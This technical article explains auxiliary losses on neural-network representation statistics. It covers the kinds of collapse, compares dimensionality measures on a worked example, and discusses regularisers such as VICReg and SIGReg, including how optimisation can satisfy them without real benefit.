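# Auxiliary Losses on Internal Representation Statistics, and How Training Can Game Them

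## Auxiliary losses and the collapse they are meant to prevent

An auxiliary loss is an extra term in the quantity a neural network minimises during training. The main term measures how badly the network performs its task, such as predicting the next word of a text. In one family of methods, the auxiliary term measures a statistic of the network's internal state: how many dimensions its internal vectors occupy, how large those vectors are, or how evenly the network spreads probability over its possible outputs. These terms are usually meant to prevent collapse, in which the network's representations or outputs lose variety that the task needs.

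### Hidden states, losses and gradients

A neural network passes its input through a stack of layers, each of which produces a vector of numbers called a hidden state, activation vector or representation. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes one hidden state per token at every layer. From the last layer it computes a raw score, or logit, for each token that might come next, then converts the logits into probabilities.

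What comes out depends on the network's weights, the millions or billions of adjustable numbers inside it. Training changes the weights $\theta$ so as to lower the loss $L$, a single number that is small when the network does well. The gradient $\nabla L$ records, for every weight, how quickly the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. Each training step moves the weights against the gradient, by an amount that the learning rate $\eta$ sets:

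$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla L$$

This update carries no information about the task beyond what the loss supplies. If a useless network and a useful one have the same loss, nothing in the update separates them. An auxiliary loss supplies a difference:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda R$$

Here $R$ is the added term and $\lambda$ is its weight, a positive number that the engineer picks. The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so each training step now combines the task's gradient with $\lambda$ times the gradient of $R$. Picking $\lambda$ is awkward because too small a weight gives the added term little effect, and too large a weight hurts performance on the task. *Slicing and Dicing* (Li, Rothermel and colleagues, 2026), a study of more than 2,000 training runs, also points out that loss terms change in size at different rates during training, so a weight that works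 early on may not work later.

Let $s$ be the statistic, computed on a batch of inputs, and let $a$ and $b$ be limits with $a < b$. The added term then usually takes one of these shapes:

| Shape | Added term $R$ | Effect on the statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise | $-s$ | pushes $s$ up without limit |
| Minimise | $s$ | pushes $s$ down without limit |
| One-sided floor | $\max(0,\ a - s)$ | pushes $s$ up while it is below $a$ |
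| Target range | $\max(0,\ a - s) + \max(0,\ s - b)$ | pushes $s$ up below $a$ and down above $b$ |

Hofmann and Mäder (2026), in *Force without transmission*, built a floor of this kind for small language models. Their statistic $Q$ compares the part of the hidden states outside their strongest direction with the part along it. The auxiliary term is $\max(0, s_0 - Q)$, where $s_0$ is the value of $Q$ in a healthy network. Once $Q$ reaches $s_0$, the term is zero and only the task loss shapes the weights.

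A target range makes sense for a statistic that can be either too high or too low. Output entropy, the uncertainty in the model's probabilities for the next token, is the standard example. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book about small training runs, describes a model with very low output entropy as one that keeps producing whichever answer is currently most probable, and a model with very high output entropy as incoherent. Learning happens in a band between these extremes. A controller can serve the same purpose as a two-sided penalty. It measures the statistic during training and adjusts some other part of the update in response. *STARE* (2026) describes a controller that regulates output entropy around a target value, and reports thousands of stable training steps on models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters.

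### A network that outputs a constant

The plainest case of collapse comes from self-supervised learning, in which a network learns from images that nobody has labelled. Take a photograph of a dog and make two altered views of it, $x_1$ and $x_2$, by cropping and recolouring. Feed each view to a copy of the same network $f$, with the two copies sharing their weights, and train them only to agree:

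$$L_{\text{agree}} = \lVert f(x_1) - f(x_2) \rVert^2$$

The loss is meant to make the network encode what the views share, which is the dog, and discard differences in cropping and colour. But if $f$ maps every image to the same vector $c$, the loss is $\lVert c - c\rVert^2 = 0$. This is the lowest possible loss, since a squared distance cannot be negative, yet $c$ holds no information about any image.

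This solution is also easy to approach, because shrinking the outputs always lowers the loss, whatever they encode. Multiplying them all by 0.9, for example, reduces the loss to 0.81 of its former value.

Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and Stathaki (2026), in *Three Necessary Principles for Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning*, prove a slightly stronger result. They add a second task, in which the network predicts the hidden states of masked image patches from the visible ones. The constant network still reaches zero loss, because a predictor that always outputs $c$ is always right. They also trained a small image network on agreement alone and then fitted a linear classifier to its hidden states. The classifier reached 17.3% accuracy on a dataset with ten classes, where guessing gives 10%. The same architecture reached 55.0% when trained on a fuller objective that included the patch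 prediction, a term that pushes different images apart and an explicit anti-collapse term. The agreement-only network had lost most of the information a classifier could use, although training stopped before it became constant.

An auxiliary loss can penalize the constant network. Let $s$ be the variance of the outputs across a batch of different images, and add the term $\lambda \max(0, a - s)$ to the loss. The constant network has $s = 0$, so its loss is now $\lambda a$. Any network that keeps its variance above $a$ has a lower loss if its disagreement between views adds less than $\lambda a$.

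A network can also lower its loss by collapsing partially, without making its hidden states constant. Dinh and Vo (2026), in *The JEPA Paradox in Language*, study networks that predict the hidden state of a missing piece of text as a single point. In "she drank a cup of ___" the missing word could be coffee or tea. Under squared error, the best single guess is the average of the plausible hidden states, and the remaining error equals their variance. A better predictor can't reduce that variance, but the network can reduce it by moving the hidden states for coffee and tea closer together, which makes the two harder to distinguish. When Dinh and Vo trained such a network on 100,000 English sentences, its hidden states crowded toward a common direction and it transferred poorly to other tasks. An image network trained on the same principle had neither problem.

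### Kinds of collapse

Researchers use "collapse" for several failures that need different statistics to detect. A constant network is an example of complete collapse, which *iQRL* (2024), a reinforcement learning paper, defines as an encoder that gives the same output for all observations. The sign of complete collapse is that variance falls to zero along every axis.

In dimensional collapse, the hidden states still differ between inputs, but only along a few of the available directions. *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-supervised Learning* (2021) examined a network trained with a contrastive method, which pushes the vectors of different images apart and so prevents the network from giving every image the same vector. The output vectors had 128 dimensions, but some of those dimensions had almost no variance. *On Feature Decorrelation in Self-Supervised Learning* (2021)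 traces the problem to strong correlation between axes. If two entries of a vector always rise and fall together, they hold only as much information as one.

Both of these concern differences between inputs, but a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, can also lose the differences between tokens within a single input. Its attention layers update each token's hidden state with a weighted average over other tokens, and if nothing counteracts the averaging, the hidden states grow more alike with every layer. Researchers call this rank collapse or oversmoothing. In *Why Post-Norm Transformers Collapse*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) measure it as the share of the hidden states' total squared length that lies in their common mean, which equals 1 when all tokens are identical. They show that the best a fully collapsed language model can do is predict each token in proportion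 to how often it occurs in the training data. The collapsed networks of Hofmann and Mäder had a loss of 7.55 to 7.63 nats (the unit of entropy under natural logarithms), almost the same as the 7.64 of a model that uses only token frequencies, and 1.73 to 1.94 nats above the loss of a healthy network.

Attention entropy collapse is close to the reverse. The attention weights of a token form a probability distribution $p$ over the tokens it draws on, with entropy

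$$H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

which is zero when all the weight sits on one token and greatest when the weight is even. Zhai, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2023), in *Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse*, found that very low attention entropy went together with oscillating or diverging loss. To test whether the link was causal, they sharpened the attention of an image transformer abruptly, by cutting a temperature setting to a tenth. At epoch 10 the entropy fell to near zero and training became unstable. At epoch 50 the network recovered, though with lower accuracy than an undisturbed run.

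Giorlandino and Goldt (2025), in *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them*, trace both failures to the size of the initial weights that produce attention. If these weights are too small, attention is nearly uniform and token representations converge. If they are too large, attention stays fixed on a few tokens regardless of the input. A 60-layer model started in either condition failed to train. Hofmann and Mäder's measurements are consistent with this. Attention entropy, scaled so that 1 means perfectly even, was 0.94 to 0.99 in their collapsed networks and 0.65 to 0.69 in healthy ones. Maximising attention entropy would therefore push a model toward the first failure, which is a good argument for a loss that keeps entropy within a target range.

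Output entropy is the same entropy formula applied to the model's next-token probabilities. It collapses mainly in reinforcement learning, where a model generates answers and training raises the probability of those that earn a reward. This narrows the distribution, so the model generates fewer alternatives and training then reinforces an even smaller set. In one of Verma's runs, output entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps and learning stalled. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) links deeper collapse to worse calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy.

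Some large models contain many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. In routing collapse, the router keeps selecting the same few experts. Only the selected experts receive gradient, so the others stay undertrained. Li and colleagues note that routers usually collapse this way without intervention. *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* (2026) distinguishes routing collapse from uneven load across computing devices, which slows a model down. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) notes that the usual auxiliary loss can work against the specialisation of experts when it pushes strongly toward even use.

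### When low variety is harmless

A low reading is not always a fault. A classifier with ten classes needs only nine directions to place them at equal distances from one another, however wide its hidden states are, and variance in other directions may be noise. For reinforcement learning, *iQRL* notes that complete collapse is clearly a defect but dimensional collapse is less obviously one, since designers often want a compact representation. *Laplacian Heads Improve Transformers by Smoothing Token Representations* (2026) goes further and deliberately smooths tokens together into arrangements that help with the task.

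Entropy is ambiguous in the same way. *Taming Transformer Without Using Learning Rate Warmup* (2025) reports near-zero attention entropy both in a model that trained normally and in one that crashed, and distinguishes benign from malignant collapse by the structure of the underlying weights. In reinforcement learning, output entropy should fall as a model settles on answers that work, so *Long-MDR* (2026) counts a sustained fall as collapse only when the reward has also stopped rising. A loss on entropy alone cannot apply this rule because it does not take reward into account.

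### Five premises

The case for training on a statistic of this kind rests on five premises, any of which can fail while the others hold.

1. Collapse occurs and does harm. Zhao, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of End-to-end Latent Representation Learning*, trained robot controllers that learn their own visual representation. Without any safeguard, effective rank (roughly, the number of directions the hidden states use) fell to 1.03. With a slowly updated copy of the encoder supplying the prediction targets, which is a safeguard but not an auxiliary loss, effective rank was 76.8 and success on a standard set of tasks rose from 69.95% to 94.05%. On altered versions of those tasks it rose from 2.18% to 30.43%. So the collapsed controller still managed most familiar tasks, and the damage was far worse under changed conditions.

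2. The statistic tracks the collapse. *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) reports that dimensional collapse had proved a good proxy for performance on later tasks. The relation is loose, though. In the experiments of Giakoumoglou and colleagues, the network trained on agreement alone had an effective rank of 20.0 and 17.3% accuracy, while one trained on patch prediction alone had a lower effective rank, 15.9, and 42.1% accuracy.

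3. A loss term can move the statistic. It acts only through the gradient that reaches the weights, and collapse can block that gradient. None of the terms that Hofmann and Mäder added to already collapsed networks brought the rank of the hidden states back.

4. Moving the statistic restores what was lost. Hofmann and Mäder did recover the rank by repairing the architecture instead, and the networks still finished 0.21 to 0.56 nats worse than healthy ones, though lost training time may explain part of that gap.

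5. The statistic stays informative after training has acted on it. Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to lose its value once it becomes a target, gives a general reason for doubt. Zhao and colleagues also tried a loss that pushes hidden states toward an even spread in all directions. It produced an effective rank of 76.8, the same as the slowly updated encoder, but the controllers it produced were less successful.

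## Measuring how many dimensions a representation uses

The effective rank of 76.8 in the healthy robot controllers above comes from one of several common formulas for counting dimensions, which can differ by a factor of four or more on the same data. The effect of a loss that holds dimensionality in a target range therefore depends on which formula its designer picks.

### The spectrum

Take $N$ inputs and let $h_1, \dots, h_N$ be their hidden states at one layer, each with $d$ entries, and let $\bar h$ be their mean. Their covariance matrix is

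$$C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (h_i - \bar h)(h_i - \bar h)^\top$$

The covariance matrix of the hidden states has eigenvalues $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots \ge \lambda_d \ge 0$, which are the variances of the hidden states along $d$ perpendicular directions. The first direction has the greatest variance, the second has the greatest variance among directions perpendicular to the first, and so on. This list of eigenvalues is called the spectrum.

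Hidden states are isotropic if all the eigenvalues are equal. If only $k$ eigenvalues are above zero, the hidden states lie in a $k$-dimensional subspace. Counting the nonzero eigenvalues is not very useful in practice, because even slight noise makes all of them positive. The measures below count each direction with a small eigenvalue as a fraction of a dimension, and they differ in how large that fraction is.

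To see the differences, suppose there are ten directions, one with variance 10 and nine with variance 1. The total variance is 19, and the first direction accounts for 53% of it.

### Six readings of one spectrum

**Effective rank** turns the eigenvalues into shares of the total, $p_i = \lambda_i / \sum_j \lambda_j$, and takes the exponential of their entropy:

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

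If $k$ directions share the variance equally, the entropy is $\ln k$ and the effective rank is $k$. In the example, one direction has 10/19 of the variance and the other nine have 1/19 each, so the entropy is 1.73 and the effective rank is 5.7.

**RankMe** applies the same formula to the singular values of the matrix whose rows are the hidden states. For centred hidden states, the singular values are proportional to the square roots of the eigenvalues. In this example, taking square roots reduces the ratio between strong and weak directions from 10:1 to about 3.2:1, and RankMe comes to 9.0. Papers use the name for different formulas. Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning*, define RankMe on singular values, whereas Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language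 Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, use the name for the version with covariance eigenvalues, which gives 5.7.

The **participation ratio** is $(\sum_i \lambda_i)^2 / \sum_i \lambda_i^2$. Squaring gives the strong directions more influence, and the example yields 361/109, or 3.3.

**Stable rank** is the total variance divided by the largest eigenvalue, which here is 19/10 = 1.9. It doesn't depend on how the remaining variance is spread across the other eigenvalues. Eigenvalues of 10, 9 and eight zeros would also give 1.9, although RankMe would drop from 9.0 to 2.0.

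The **eigenvalue decay exponent**, or αReQ, is the steepness of a straight line fitted to the eigenvalues on logarithmic axes, assuming that the spectrum follows a power law, $\lambda_i \propto i^{-\alpha}$. Fitting the line to all ten eigenvalues gives $\alpha = 0.72$, but leaving out the first gives $\alpha = 0$ because the other nine are equal. The fitting range also matters in real networks. On a flower-recognition dataset, Arputharaj and colleagues found that the correlation between α and accuracy was +0.32 with one fitting range and −0.29 with another.

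**IsoScore** comes from Rudman, Gillman and colleagues (2021), in *IsoScore*. It runs from 0, for data on a line, to 1, for data spread evenly over all dimensions. The procedure rescales the list of eigenvalues to a fixed length, measures its distance from a list of ones, and converts that distance into a fraction of dimensions used. The algebra simplifies to

$$\text{IsoScore} = \frac{\text{participation ratio} - 1}{d - 1}$$

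so the example scores 0.26. Here too a name covers two formulas. Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, compute an "IsoScore" from the entropy of the eigenvalues, and that version gives 0.75.

| Measure | Formula | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| RankMe | $\exp(-\sum q_i \ln q_i)$, with $q_i = \sqrt{\lambda_i} / \sum_j \sqrt{\lambda_j}$ | 9.0 |
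| Effective rank | $\exp(-\sum p_i \ln p_i)$, with $p_i = \lambda_i / \sum_j \lambda_j$ | 5.7 |
| Participation ratio | $(\sum \lambda_i)^2 / \sum \lambda_i^2$ | 3.3 |
| Stable rank | $\sum \lambda_i / \lambda_1$ | 1.9 |
| Decay exponent | $\alpha$ in $\lambda_i \propto i^{-\alpha}$ | 0.72, or 0 without the first eigenvalue |
| IsoScore | (participation ratio − 1) / ($d$ − 1) | 0.26 |

A target range for dimensionality is meaningful only once the measure is chosen. If an engineer adds a loss that keeps dimensionality between 4 and 8, and the measure is effective rank, this network is already inside the range and the loss does nothing. Measured by RankMe, it is above the range, so the loss would concentrate the hidden states. Measured by the participation ratio or stable rank, it is below the range, so the loss would spread them out.

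All six measures in the table share two limitations. They depend only on the sizes of the eigenvalues, so swapping the variances of a direction that encodes a text's topic and a direction full of noise leaves every measure unchanged. They are also unaffected by overall scale. If a network shrinks all its outputs toward a constant, as the agreement loss in the previous section encourages, the ratios between eigenvalues stay the same, and so do the measures, until the variance vanishes. Detecting complete collapse requires a separate check on the variance.

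### Sample size, centring and layer

After centring, $N$ hidden states span at most $N - 1$ dimensions. With a batch of 64 vectors, each with 4,096 entries, none of the four counts can exceed 63, whatever the network. Small samples also give low readings well before they reach this limit. For Gaussian data spread evenly over $d$ dimensions, the participation ratio of a sample is about $dN/(d+N)$, so 1,000 vectors in 1,000 dimensions give a reading near 500. Li and colleagues say their measurements require roughly 10,000 samples. An auxiliary loss is usually computed on only the current batch, so a target taken from a large offline measurement may be unattainable.

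The result also depends on which vectors go into the sample. Li and colleagues use the last token of each text, which measures how texts differ from one another. Wei, Tan and colleagues, in *Diff-eRank* (2024), compute a separate covariance for the tokens of each sentence, which measures variety within one input. A network can lose either kind of variety without losing the other.

Subtracting the mean can change the result more than the choice of formula does. Suppose the mean of the ten-direction hidden states has squared length 100 and points along the strongest direction. Without subtracting it, the largest eigenvalue becomes 110. Effective rank falls from 5.7 to 1.5, the participation ratio from 3.3 to 1.2 and RankMe from 9.0 to 5.5, even though the differences between hidden states are unchanged. But subtracting the mean can hide oversmoothing, because it removes the common mean that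 the tokens converge to.

Two older measures of isotropy depend even more strongly on the mean. One is the average cosine similarity between random pairs of vectors, which is near 1 when they all point the same way. The other is the partition score, which is the smallest value of $Z(c) = \sum_i \exp(c^\top h_i)$ over a set of directions $c$, divided by the largest. Rudman and colleagues show that subtracting the mean gives near-perfect isotropy scores on both, whatever the shape of the data. This matters in practice because the mean vector of GPT-2's hidden states on a Wikipedia corpus has entries as large as 198.

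Effective rank also depends on where in the network it is measured. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, collected 10 million vectors per site from models in the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and GPT-2 families. The outputs of attention layers had an effective rank of about 60% of the available dimensions. The figure was about 90% for the outputs of the feed-forward layers and for the residual stream, the running hidden state to which every layer adds its output. When the researchers removed the entire attention output in the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, restoring 39.1% of its dimensions was enough to recover 99% of the lost performance. The same recovery took 96.9% of the dimensions for the residual stream. However, a high percentage does not mean that the variance is evenly spread, because Wang and colleagues compute effective rank from singular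 values. The ten-direction example also scores 90% on that formula, with more than half of its variance in one direction.

### Geometry over the course of training

None of this matters much for a diagnostic if the statistic tracks quality anyway. Networks that weren't trained to optimize the statistic provide the cleanest test of whether it does.

Li and colleagues measured checkpoints from two families of openly released language models, OLMo-2 (1 and 7 billion parameters) and Pythia (160 million to 12 billion). At each checkpoint, they ran 15,000 web texts through the model and took the last-layer hidden state of the final token. The training loss fell almost steadily, but the effective rank of these hidden states went through three phases. It dropped sharply while the learning rate was still ramping up, then grew two- to threefold, and then shrank again as variance concentrated in the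 strongest directions.

During the growth phase, the models' predictions came to resemble predictions based on counts of short word sequences in the training data, and the resemblance peaked near the end of that phase. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, rose mostly during the later contraction. A loss that stopped effective rank from falling would work against that contraction, when the models were improving.

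Across checkpoints, effective rank correlated with accuracy on SciQ, a multiple-choice science test, at −0.62 to −0.89 depending on the model, and the decay exponent correlated with it at +0.54 to +0.84. Both results link more concentrated hidden states to better answers. But SciQ accuracy also rose during the growth phase, when rank was increasing, so the sign of the correlation depends on which part of training most of the checkpoints come from. Checkpoints from a single run are also weak evidence because any quantity that drifts steadily through training will correlate with accuracy.

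The phases seem to need only ordinary conditions. Li and colleagues reproduced them in a small linear model where some tokens were much more frequent than others and the hidden state had fewer dimensions than the vocabulary had tokens. When they removed either condition, the representation just expanded and levelled off.

In later training stages of an 8-billion-parameter model, fine-tuning on example answers and on human preferences raised effective rank, while reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers lowered it. The fall in rank accompanied both a gain and a loss in performance. After 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning, the model solved more competition mathematics problems than its starting point when given 16 attempts at each, but fewer when given 256.

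Wei and colleagues also treat a fall in rank as a sign of improvement. They compared trained and untrained versions of five OPT language models, from 125 million to 13 billion parameters. On PIQA, a test of physical common sense, the drop in effective rank grew from 4.6 in the smallest model to 7.3 in the largest, as accuracy rose from 61.9% to 76.7%. But the five models differ mainly in size, so size could account for both trends.

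### Comparisons across many models

Kulkarni and colleagues trained 108 small language models with 4 to 75 million parameters on 8 to 128 billion tokens, varying the batch size, the learning rate and its schedule, and weight decay (which keeps weights small). They mainly studied the unembedding matrix, which converts the last hidden state into logits, but also measured the hidden states.

| Effective rank of | Correlation with loss | After controlling for training settings |
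|---|---|---|
| Unembedding matrix | −0.70 | −0.13 |
| Last-layer hidden states | +0.77 | −0.12 |

These are rank correlations. Before any correction, higher rank in the matrix is associated with lower (better) loss, while higher rank in the hidden states is associated with higher loss. Both associations nearly disappear when the training settings are held fixed. Adding either statistic to a prediction based on model size, compute and token count increased the explained variance by less than one percentage point.

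In individual runs, a higher effective rank did not reliably mean a lower loss. Among models with 28 million parameters and a loss near 5, the effective rank of the unembedding matrix ranged from 40% to 80% of its maximum. Larger batches consistently raised the rank, but loss was lowest at an intermediate batch size. Ending training at a tenth of the peak learning rate, instead of near zero, gave higher rank and worse loss.

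Earlier work had blamed low rank for a failure in Pythia-14M, whose loss gets worse late in training, just as the rank of its unembedding matrix drops abruptly. Kulkarni and colleagues trained a model of the same size that reached a low rank more gradually, and its loss never worsened. Very low rank was still harmful in some of the 4-million-parameter models, which had good loss but deteriorated severely when the researchers stored their weights at lower numerical precision. So rank may carry some information about robustness that the ordinary loss does not.

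Arputharaj and colleagues examined 260 existing image models on six classification datasets. The correlation between RankMe and accuracy ranged from 0.09 to 0.46 when all models were pooled. It was much stronger within a single architecture, where 23 of 24 combinations of architecture and dataset showed a significant positive correlation, as high as 0.94.

Much of RankMe's apparent success within an architecture probably comes from the width of the hidden state. Wider models have more directions to count and also tend to be more accurate. When the same researchers divided RankMe by width, only one of the 24 correlations was still significantly positive, and eight were significantly negative.

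Stable rank did better among the 32 self-supervised models, where it correlated positively with accuracy on all six datasets (0.37 to 0.89). Among supervised models, the correlation was significant on only three datasets, and on one of those it was negative. The difference makes some sense because many self-supervised methods push representations apart, and a low stable rank may mean they have failed to do so.

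The most consistent predictor was a measure of another kind, intrinsic dimension. It estimates how many coordinates are needed to describe the hidden states locally, even if they lie on a curved surface that bends through many directions. For each point, let $\mu_i$ be the distance to the second-nearest neighbour divided by the distance to the nearest. In many dimensions the two distances are usually similar, and the estimate is

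$$\hat d = \frac{N}{\sum_i \ln \mu_i}$$

Lower intrinsic dimension went with higher accuracy on all six datasets, with correlations from −0.18 to −0.76, and on five of them the correlation remained after correcting for parameter count. The best of these image models tended to have hidden states that varied in few directions locally, and often had a high RankMe too. Both can be true of the same representation because even a two-dimensional sheet can curve through many dimensions. A designer who wants "higher dimensionality" therefore has to decide whether to raise intrinsic dimension or RankMe.

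### Contraction as an early warning

A statistic that predicts final quality poorly could still warn of failure during a run. Zhang (2026) argues in *Silent Collapse* that internal contraction precedes visible failure when a language model trains repeatedly on text from its own earlier versions. In all five runs on a corpus of simple children's stories, contraction began before visible collapse, with medians of generation 4 and generation 6 respectively.

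Zhang tracks output entropy on 2,000 fixed prompts and how far the average hidden state moves between generations. Neither measures dimensionality, though, and Zhang leaves effective rank to future work. The average hidden state is a single vector, so it has no spectrum from which to compute effective rank.

The lead time also depends on the thresholds. Contraction means entropy has fallen below half its initial value, and visible collapse means perplexity, a standard measure of prediction error, has risen to five times its minimum and never recovers. In a single run with GPT-2, entropy crossed its threshold at generation 4. By then perplexity had climbed from a low of 23.0 to 50.1, which most engineers would notice, but it did not reach five times the minimum until generation 7. Entropy did give some early signal, because it had been falling since the first generation, while perplexity was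 still improving.

Entropy also gave a false alarm when a tenth of the training text was real. It dropped below half by generation 2 but then recovered, and the model never collapsed. In the story experiments, a controller that cut the share of synthetic text as entropy fell prevented collapse. A fixed synthetic share of 27%, chosen afterwards to match the controller's average, also prevented collapse and ended with slightly lower perplexity.

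### Why correlation does not show what raising the statistic would do

Even if models with higher effective rank reliably performed better, a loss that raises effective rank might not improve performance. In Kulkarni and colleagues' experiments, batch size affects both effective rank and performance. A larger batch averages the gradient over more tokens, so frequent tokens dominate it less, and effective rank rises as a by-product. An added loss would raise the rank without changing the batch size or whatever benefit comes from it.

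Hidden states can also reach the same dimension count in many ways, some of which add no useful information. In the ten-direction example, stretching each weak direction by a factor of $\sqrt{10}$ makes all the eigenvalues 10 and raises all four dimension counts to 10, but a linear classifier could undo the stretching, so the hidden states hold the same information as before. Adding independent noise of variance 9 to every direction raises the participation ratio from 3.3 to 9.4 and makes the information harder to recover. Ordinary training may rarely produce a high rank in either of these ways, but training with a loss term that directly rewards higher rank can, because the gradient of that term does not distinguish useful variance from useless variance.

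Li and colleagues came closer to an intervention when they deleted the ten strongest directions from the hidden states of a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. SciQ accuracy barely changed, going from 83.8% to 84.9%. Keeping only those ten directions cut it to 22.5%, about what guessing among four options would give. Such a deletion can greatly change the statistics. For a power-law spectrum with $\alpha = 1$ and 2,048 directions, it raises stable rank from about 8 to 58. The directions that dominate the measurement were therefore not needed for accuracy on this task.

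The weak correlations do not prove that rank is unimportant either. If training settings determine almost all of the variation in rank, holding them fixed leaves little variation from which to detect an effect, so the partial correlation would be near zero whether or not rank matters. Kulkarni and colleagues call for experiments that change the rank directly and hold everything else constant. They advise practitioners to tune batch size and weight decay instead of adding a rank term to the loss, but none of their 108 models had such a term.

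## Losses that spread representations out

Other researchers have intervened directly by adding a loss that spreads hidden states over more directions, whereas the networks compared in the previous section were not trained to reach a particular dimensionality. In some experiments, the added loss enabled a model to learn when it otherwise learned nothing, but in others it made a working model slightly worse.

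### VICReg: a floor on variance and a penalty on covariance

Bardes, Ponce and LeCun introduced VICReg (variance-invariance-covariance regularisation) in 2022. It keeps the agreement loss from the first section and adds two terms to prevent collapse. Let $z_j$ be entry $j$ of the $d$-dimensional output, and let $C$ be the covariance matrix over a batch:

$$R_{\text{var}} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j} \max\Big(0,\ 1 - \sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(z_j) + \varepsilon}\Big) \qquad R_{\text{cov}} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i \ne j} C_{ij}^2$$

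The variance term penalises every entry whose standard deviation is below 1, but not those above it. The tiny constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the square root stable. A network could satisfy the variance term alone by setting every entry to the same number, provided that number varies enough across inputs. The covariance term penalises this solution because the copies would have a large covariance.

The square root matters when the outputs are close to collapse. The gradient of the variance is proportional to each output's distance from the mean, so it shrinks as the outputs converge. The square root adds a division by the standard deviation, which shrinks at the same rate, so the outward push stays about equally strong until the outputs are almost identical.

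Both terms reach zero when the entries are uncorrelated and each has a standard deviation of at least 1. This condition is weaker than isotropy. The ten-direction example from the previous section, with one variance of 10 and nine of 1, meets it if the directions line up with the axes, even though its participation ratio is only 3.3. In practice, the agreement term shrinks the outputs and pulls large variances down toward 1.

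Uncorrelated entries can still depend on one another. Suppose a network extracts a single angle $\theta$ from each image and outputs $\cos\theta, \sin\theta, \cos 2\theta, \sin 2\theta, \ldots$ If all angles are equally common, these entries are uncorrelated and have equal variance. All the dimension counts based on eigenvalues are then at their maximum, even though $\theta$ alone determines the whole vector.

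The covariance matrix has $d^2$ entries, or 67 million at the 8,192 dimensions that Bardes, Ponce and LeCun used. The designer must also balance three loss terms. In *Sub-JEPA*, Zhao, Nie and colleagues (2026) count several sensitive settings as a drawback of PLDM, a planning method for simulated robots that relies on VICReg.

### Bonuses for volume or effective rank

A designer can also reward an overall measure of spread. Two natural choices, written in terms of the covariance eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ and their shares of the total $p_i$, are

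$$R_{\text{logdet}} = -\log\det(C + \varepsilon I) = -\sum_i \ln(\lambda_i + \varepsilon) \qquad R_{\text{erank}} = -\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

The determinant is the product of the eigenvalues, so it measures the volume that the hidden states fill. For a fixed total variance, its logarithm is greatest when all the eigenvalues are equal. The logarithm is 2.3 in the ten-direction example and would be 6.4 if the same total variance were spread evenly. But doubling the length of every hidden state adds 13.9 without changing the shape of their distribution. A loss that rewards a larger log-determinant therefore has no minimum unless the designer limits the size of the hidden states.

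Effective rank ignores overall scale, so inflating the hidden states doesn't raise this bonus, but shrinking them toward a constant doesn't lower it either.

The log-determinant bonus pushes each eigenvalue up with gradient $1/(\lambda_i + \varepsilon)$, so it pushes hardest on the weakest directions, which are often noise. The effective-rank bonus enlarges every direction whose share of the variance is below a threshold, one divided by the effective rank, and shrinks every direction above it. In the example, the threshold is 1/5.7, or about 18%, so the bonus would shrink the strong direction, which has 53% of the variance, and enlarge the nine weak ones, which have 5% each.

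Computing eigenvalues or determinants takes time proportional to $d^3$, and a batch smaller than $d$ leaves some eigenvalues at zero. Rudman and Eickhoff (2023), in *Stable Anisotropic Regularization*, dealt with small batches by blending the batch covariance with one computed from 250,000 token vectors, which they refreshed after every pass through the data. Without the blending, performance dropped by up to about 6%. Their method, I-STAR, adds

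$$\lambda\,(1 - \text{IsoScore}^\star)$$

to the task loss, where IsoScore$^\star$ is IsoScore computed on the blended covariance. Since IsoScore is a rescaled participation ratio, a positive $\lambda$ amounts to a bonus for a higher participation ratio. A negative $\lambda$ rewards concentration instead, which lets the same loss test both directions.

### SIGReg: matching a Gaussian one line at a time

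SIGReg comes from LeJEPA, which Balestriero and LeCun published in 2025. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) predicts the hidden state of a missing or future part of its input, such as the next frame of a video, rather than its pixels. SIGReg pushes the hidden states of different inputs toward a standard Gaussian distribution, which has mean 0 and variance 1 in every direction.

Comparing two distributions in hundreds of dimensions is difficult, so SIGReg draws $M$ random unit vectors $u_m$ and compares them along one line at a time:

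$$R_{\text{SIG}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} T\big(u_m^\top z_1, \dots, u_m^\top z_N\big)$$

$$T(x_1, \dots, x_N) = N\int \Big|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n} e^{itx_n} - e^{-t^2/2}\Big|^2 w(t)\,dt$$

Here $T$ is the Epps–Pulley statistic, a common test of whether a sample is Gaussian. It averages $e^{itx}$ over the sample and compares the result with $e^{-t^2/2}$, the value for a standard Gaussian, over a range of $t$ weighted by $w$. By the Cramér–Wold theorem, a distribution that is Gaussian along every line is Gaussian as a whole, so the penalty is lowest when the representations follow an isotropic Gaussian with fixed variance. A network that maps every input to the same representation has a high penalty because its projections onto any line all fall on one point.

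The penalty for partial collapse is much smaller. Suppose a network uses only half of its 192 dimensions, with a variance of 2 in each. Because a random line mixes used and unused dimensions, the variance along it is usually between 0.9 and 1.1, close to the target of 1. In a batch of 128, chance alone causes errors of about that size. The single-angle network above nearly passes too, because a random mixture of many sines and cosines looks much like a bell curve.

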